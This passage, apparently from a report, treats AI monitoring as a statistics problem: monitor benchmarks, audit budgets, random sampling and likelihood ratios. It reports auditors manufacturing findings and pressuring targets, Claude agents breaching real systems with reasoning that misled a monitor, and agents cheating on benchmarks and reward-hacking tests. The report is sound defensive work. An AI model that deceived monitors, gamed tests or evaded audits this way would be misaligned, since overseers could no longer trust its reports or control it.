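A better monitor could reduce both missed misbehaviour and false alarms, but some apparent improvements reduce one only by increasing the other. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, each requiring a yes-or-no verdict. The examples came in pairs, with one misbehaving and one benign response to the same request, so a model couldn't do well just by flagging certain tasks.

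Models that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation between the two rates was only moderate (−0.54). GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast did fairly well on both, while many others did worse on both than at least one other model. Asking a monitor to quote evidence for its verdict helped it catch violations of safety rules and permissions, but false alarms rose sharply, perhaps because a model required to find evidence will cite harmless text. The same request did little to help it catch sycophancy and bias, where there is often no single incriminating passage to quote.

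The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of misbehaviour, then tested it on a kind that was not in the training data, in which models exploited loopholes in coding tasks.

| Training | Misbehaviour caught | Benign responses flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 35% | 1.5 |
| Insecure code | 14% | 6% | 2.3 |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 93% | 89% | 1.04 |
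| All the training data | 30% | 7% | 4.3 |

Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the training generalises poorly, because the model trained on all the data misses 70% of these cases, up from 49% before training. But its flags are now much stronger evidence. Training seems to have made the model more reluctant to flag anything, as well as somewhat better at telling good responses from bad. If its scores follow normal distributions, the trained model would catch about 71% of these cases at the original false positive rate of 35%. Developers can't adjust the threshold when a monitor gives only a yes-or-no verdict, which is a good reason to ask monitors for scores and to set the threshold again after any training.

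The model trained on sycophantic answers has the opposite problem. It flags 93% of the misbehaviour but also 89% of the benign responses, so its flags, like sign A, are nearly useless for distinguishing the two.

### Auditors that manufacture findings

Training can also teach an AI auditor to report problems that don't exist. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question another model and try to discover what is wrong with it. They trained it mostly on models with a hidden behaviour written into their instructions.

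The researchers first rewarded the auditor according to how concerning its results looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings and to pressure the target into confessing. They then tried a pass-or-fail reward on targets that all had a hidden behaviour. This auditor became aggressive and manipulative, and reported conclusions it had not established. Because every target had something to find, it had no reason to learn when to report that nothing was wrong.

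A third approach, in which a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one, worked better. Half of the training used targets with no hidden behaviour, and Rosu and Wang found that these targets were necessary to keep false positives low. The resulting auditor ran systematic experiments, such as changing the wording of a scenario, instead of pushing for a confession. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false positives.

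If that last score means one false report for every 250 benign targets, the auditor's false positive rate is 0.4%, far better than a monitor's 5%. If only one target in a thousand had a hidden behaviour, the auditor would still make about four false reports for each true one, even if it caught them all. But developers usually audit a few models before release, not thousands of transcripts a day, and a new model is probably much more likely than one in a thousand to have some hidden flaw.

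## How to spend a limited review budget

Even a well-tested monitor can flag more transcripts than people have time to read closely, and it will miss some misaligned runs. Research on AI control, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned, has made the audit budget a standard part of safety experiments. Statisticians and tax authorities have worked for much longer on how to choose what to check.

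### Highest scores, random picks or a mixture

In the example with signs A and B, sign B appears in 540 of the 100,000 transcripts, including 40 of the 100 misaligned ones. A team with time for 540 reviews could read every transcript with sign B, pick transcripts at random, or do some of each. In the two rows below that combine these methods, the random picks come from the transcripts without sign B.

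| Reviews of transcripts with sign B | Random reviews | Misaligned transcripts read, on average | Chance of reading a misaligned transcript without sign B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 440 | 100 | 33 | 6% |
| 270 | 270 | 20 | 15% |
| 0 | 540 | 0.5 | 28% |

Reading only the transcripts with sign B finds by far the most cases, but it doesn't show how many the sign misses. The team would find the same 40 cases whether the other 99,460 transcripts contained no misaligned runs, 60 or 600, and the sign's sensitivity would be 100%, 40% or 6%. To estimate what a monitor misses, someone has to read transcripts it didn't flag.

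Each random review replaces a review of a flagged transcript, which has a 7.4% chance of finding a misaligned run, so for every 100 random reviews the team misses about seven cases it would otherwise have found. If a review costs $50 and a missed case costs $1 million, random reviews are still worth paying for, so it would be better to add them to the budget than to take them from the flagged transcripts.

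Random reviews also make it harder for agents to predict when someone will check their work. Partly for this reason, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends auditing some runs at random as well as those that cross a monitoring threshold.

### How many random reviews are enough?

The rule of three, which gives the number of benign runs developers should test, also applies to random reviews. If a share p of transcripts is misaligned, a team that reads about 3/p randomly chosen transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned one. At a base rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 reviews. With 540 reviews the chance is 42%, and with 700 it is about 50%.

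The 3,000 is a minimum. Transcripts without sign B have a lower base rate, 0.06%, so reviewers would have to read about 5,000 of them to come across one of the 60 cases that sign B misses. If they recognise only half of the misaligned runs they read, they need to read twice as many. At 100 random reviews a week, even 5,000 would take almost a year, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

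Finding one case also gives only a rough estimate of how common misaligned runs are. If 3,000 random reviews turn up one misaligned run, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from less than 0.001% to about 0.19%. Estimating the rate to within about half of its true value takes roughly 15 cases, which means 15,000 random reviews if the base rate is 0.1%.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited a random sample of tax returns each year. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS keeps these research audits separate from its ordinary ones, which go to returns that look likely to be wrong. The IRS uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train the model that scores returns for ordinary audits. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the IRS has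 been under pressure to do fewer.

Henderson and colleagues used the random tax audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate a single programme that would both collect money and estimate underreporting. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment collected plenty of money but produced substantially biased estimates of total underreporting. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias.

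Their own method is more likely to select riskier returns, and it corrects for this by weighting each audited return by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the team does the same and splits its 540 reviews evenly between transcripts with sign B and those without. It reads half of the transcripts with sign B, so each misaligned one it finds counts as two. It reads one in 368 of the others, so each misaligned one counts as 368. On average, this gives the right total of 100. But in 85% of batches the team finds no misaligned runs among the transcripts without sign B, and the estimate is about 40. In most of the rest it finds one, and the estimate is about 408. An unbiased estimate can therefore be badly wrong for nearly every batch, and the team would have to average over many batches before relying on it.

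The AI model that scored the transcripts shouldn't also read the random sample, because it may overlook the same misaligned runs twice.

### Taking a second look

A team can save time by checking flagged transcripts quickly and studying only those that still look suspicious. Suppose a second reviewer with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% checks the 540 transcripts with sign B. That leaves 36 of the 40 misaligned transcripts and 25 of the 500 benign ones, so the positive predictive value rises from 7.4% to 59%.

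If the quick check takes five minutes and a full investigation takes two hours, the two stages together take about 167 hours, compared with 1,080 hours for investigating all 540. The second reviewer misses four real cases and can't catch the 60 that never showed sign B.

This calculation assumes that the second reviewer wrongly flags 5% of benign transcripts with sign B. A rate measured on ordinary benign transcripts may be far too low here, because the 500 in this pile all contain something that looked bad enough to flag. For example, if sign B is a deleted log and the second reviewer also tends to flag deleted logs, it will keep many of the same harmless transcripts.

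| Second reviewer's false positive rate on benign transcripts with sign B | Misaligned transcripts left | Benign transcripts left | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 25 | 59% |
| 20% | 36 | 100 | 26% |
| 50% | 36 | 250 | 13% |
| 90% | 36 | 450 | 7.4% |

In the last row, the second stage brings no benefit and loses four real cases. The detector of hijacked agents described earlier had about three times as many false positives on hard negatives as on ordinary benign runs. If the same were true here, the second stage's false positive rate would be about 15% and the positive predictive value 32%, still well above 7.4%. A team can find out which row applies by measuring the second reviewer's false positive rate on benign transcripts that the first stage flagged.

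Giving the two stages different evidence should make their mistakes overlap less. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on several incidents from 2026 in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most worrying incident, the agent's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the activity was harmless, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. In another incident, the monitor probably caught the agent only because the agent acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. It may therefore be best to have one reviewer read everything and another see only the actions and their results, and to investigate if either finds something suspicious. This would produce more false alarms than requiring both to agree.

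### When likelihood ratios can be multiplied

The second reviewer's verdict is also a sign, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying this by sign B's ratio of 80 and the starting odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 1.44 to 1. This multiplication is valid only if the verdict and sign B are independent given whether misalignment is present, which people often forget to check.

Write S₁ and S₂ for two signs and M for misalignment. The likelihood ratio for seeing both is

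$$\frac{P(S_1, S_2 \mid M)}{P(S_1, S_2 \mid \text{not } M)} = \frac{P(S_1 \mid M)}{P(S_1 \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(S_2 \mid S_1, M)}{P(S_2 \mid S_1, \text{not } M)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of S₂ among transcripts that already show S₁. It equals the ordinary likelihood ratio of S₂ if the signs are independent among misaligned runs and also among benign runs. They don't have to be independent across all transcripts, where two good signs will tend to occur together because both are more common in misaligned runs.

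Suppose sign C is a final report that leaves out a change the agent made. It appears in 50% of misaligned runs and 5% of benign ones, a ratio of 10. Multiplying this by sign B's ratio of 80 gives 800, which would mean that 44% of transcripts with both signs are misaligned. But agents may treat deleting logs as routine tidying that needs no mention. Suppose 60% of the benign agents that delete a log leave the deletion out of their reports, compared with 90% of the misaligned ones.

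| | Misaligned, both signs | Benign, both signs | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the signs were independent | 20 | about 25 | 44% |
| With the overlap | 36 | about 300 | 11% |

Once the reviewer knows that the agent deleted a log, sign C has a ratio of only 1.5, so the combined ratio is 120. Multiplying the signs' separate ratios gives 800, which makes the transcript look about four times as likely to be misaligned as it is.

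The error grows when a list contains several versions of one sign. Suppose a monitor looks for the words "test", "scenario", "evaluation", "benchmark" and "grader", each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the words always appear together, finding all five is no stronger evidence than finding one, and raises the probability of misalignment from 0.1% to 0.2%. A monitor that multiplies the five ratios gets a combined ratio of 32 and a probability of 3.1%.

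Multiplying the ratios for two warning signs can also understate the evidence. Many benign agents read passwords, and many contact outside websites, but few may do both in the same run. If misaligned agents often do both, the combination can be much stronger evidence of misalignment than the product of the two ratios suggests.

The safest way to judge a combination of warning signs is to count how often it appears in benign runs. This is practical for two or three signs, but ten signs have 1,024 possible combinations, most of which will be too rare to count. With enough labelled runs, a team can fit a statistical model such as logistic regression, which estimates the signs' weights together and so avoids counting overlapping signs as separate evidence. With few labelled runs, it is probably better to use only the strongest sign from each group of similar ones.

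### Searching many transcripts together

Reading transcripts one at a time can miss misconduct spread across several of them. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduces Meerkat, a system that searches whole collections. It groups similar transcripts into clusters. An AI agent then explores the clusters, compares transcripts and looks more closely at anything suspicious. The agent scores each transcript and identifies sets of transcripts that together break a rule written in ordinary language.

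In the hardest tests, six conversations in a collection of about 600 each contained part of a harmful project. A monitor that judged each conversation separately was almost useless, because no single conversation broke the rule. On the biology version, Meerkat's average precision was 0.142, compared with about 0.01 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. This is a large improvement, but a reviewer working down Meerkat's list would still read many harmless conversations.

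The advantage was smaller for reward hacking, which is usually visible within one transcript and which ordinary monitors already caught fairly well. An AI agent that searched without the clusters tended to fail on larger collections. The clusters may help by showing how often an action occurs in benign transcripts, since a reviewer may find an action odd in one transcript but ordinary after seeing it in fifty similar ones.

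Stein and colleagues also tested whether putting more effort into each search helps. They ran Meerkat on one difficult case ten times at each of four effort levels. One of the ten runs ranked the transcripts better than chance at the lowest level, compared with five at the highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning. With so few runs, luck could explain much of the difference. Running the search several times would raise the chance that at least one run succeeds, but the team would still have to work out which one.

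Meerkat found real cases that earlier reviews had missed. In CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, it found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), about four times the rate in earlier audits. It also examined 364 transcripts from the top entry on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The entry's developers had given the agent files containing the exact answers to two tasks. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of runs that mentioned these files with results from the next-best entry using the same model, the top entry's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and it dropped to 14th place. They confirmed the cases by hand, but nobody knows how many more they would have found by reading every transcript in full.

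### What two large reviews cost and found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 of AI model time investigating the Hugging Face breach. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

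AI agents did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR thinks careful people with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they couldn't have finished in the time available. The investigators therefore had to spend some of their budget checking the AI's work.

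METR also used random sampling to check its collection of transcripts for gaps. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. A sample of 100 would almost certainly reveal a gap of 10% or 20%, but it would be far too small to find one misaligned run in a thousand.

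Anthropic's search for similar incidents was much broader and shallower. It began with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But Anthropic had used an AI agent to select these transcripts, and the agent had missed some. The missed transcripts, discovered in August while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, contained a fourth incident. No review of the original 141,000, whether complete or by random sample, would have found it.

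Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents (seven runs) and no others as severe.

Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, and only one in 1.3 million came from these incidents. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, people would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms. At METR's cost of roughly $300 a transcript, reviewing all 9.2 million would have cost about $2.8 billion. Claude's reviews must have cost far less, presumably because they were less thorough or the transcripts were much shorter.

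The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but with only four cases its sensitivity could still be as low as about 40%. Anthropic also knew about the incidents when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones.

Random sampling can't practically rule out rare incidents among the 472 million transcripts that the scan skipped. If someone read 3,000 of them and found nothing, up to 0.1%, or 472,000, could still contain an incident. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million random reviews. To find events this rare, developers depend on broad automated searches and on other sources, such as reports from the organisations that agents attack.

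### Audits that change what agents learn

During training, a developer can use audits to discourage misconduct as well as find it. For discouraging it, the best transcripts to audit are the ones where the result would change the model's behaviour most.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to spend a limited review budget, using small models that were learning to solve programming problems. A model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. A simple test decided whether each attempt passed, but the model could pass it without solving the problem. A stricter test could catch these false passes, but the budget allowed it on only a third of the passing attempts.

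When few of the 16 attempts in a group pass, a hack that passes scores well above the average, so training reinforces it strongly. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passes first. At the start, about a quarter of attempts were hacks.

| Which passing attempts they audited | Hacks in the last ten training steps |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | close to 0% |
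| Groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Single attempts at random | 46% to 56% |
| None | 53% |

The targeted audits also needed about half as many strict tests, because fewer attempts passed once the hacking stopped. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted audits caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of audits that took groups in random order. This lead is fairly small, so much of the benefit probably came from correcting the hacks that training would have reinforced most.

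Targeting failed when the budget was too small. Auditing 10% of passing attempts still left hacks at 40% to 45% of attempts at the end, while auditing 20% almost eliminated them. The models were small, the researchers tested only two kinds of task, and the strict test was reliable. The behaviour was also already common, so the results don't show how to find one misaligned run in a thousand.

The size of the penalty mattered too. A passing attempt earned 3.5 points, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a hack that the researchers caught −2.5. If they audited a third of passing attempts at random, a hack earned about 1.5 points on average, still more than an ordinary failure. Random audits would have had to cover half of the passing attempts to remove this incentive. When a caught hack instead earned 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure, even targeted audits worked no better than random ones.

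Economists have a general rule for such cases. If q is the chance of getting caught, F the penalty and G the gain from misconduct, then misconduct doesn't pay when

$$q \times F > G$$

A large enough penalty can therefore make up for infrequent audits. If the gain from misconduct is 1 and the developer audits 1% of runs, the penalty has to exceed 100. In Gans and Holden's model (*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, 2026), rare random audits can deter every type of AI agent if evidence of misconduct survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance which runs the developer will audit, and the penalty can be larger than the reward for the task. If an agent can easily destroy the evidence, no penalty or audit rate will deter every type.

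Gans and Holden use these conditions to explain the Hugging Face breach. Evidence of the main violation survived, but the agents expected disqualification at worst. Many had tasks they couldn't complete legitimately, so they had nothing to lose by breaking the rules. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked. One remedy is to give agents some credit for stopping when a task is impossible, which reduces what they gain from misconduct without requiring extra audits.

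Li and colleagues' results suggest that large penalties are less dependable than the formula implies. In one set of runs, they audited 40% of passing attempts and gave each caught hack −11.5 points. Hacking should then have been a clear loss, but it persisted or returned in three of the four runs. One likely reason is that their training method rescales scores within each group, which limits the effect of any single penalty. Gans and Holden also acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change what an agent prefers to do.

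In their model, fewer agents misbehave when audits become more frequent, but those that still do may try harder to hide it, so the audits can catch a smaller share of them. A developer who doubles the number of audits and finds fewer cases therefore can't assume that misconduct has fallen by the same proportion.
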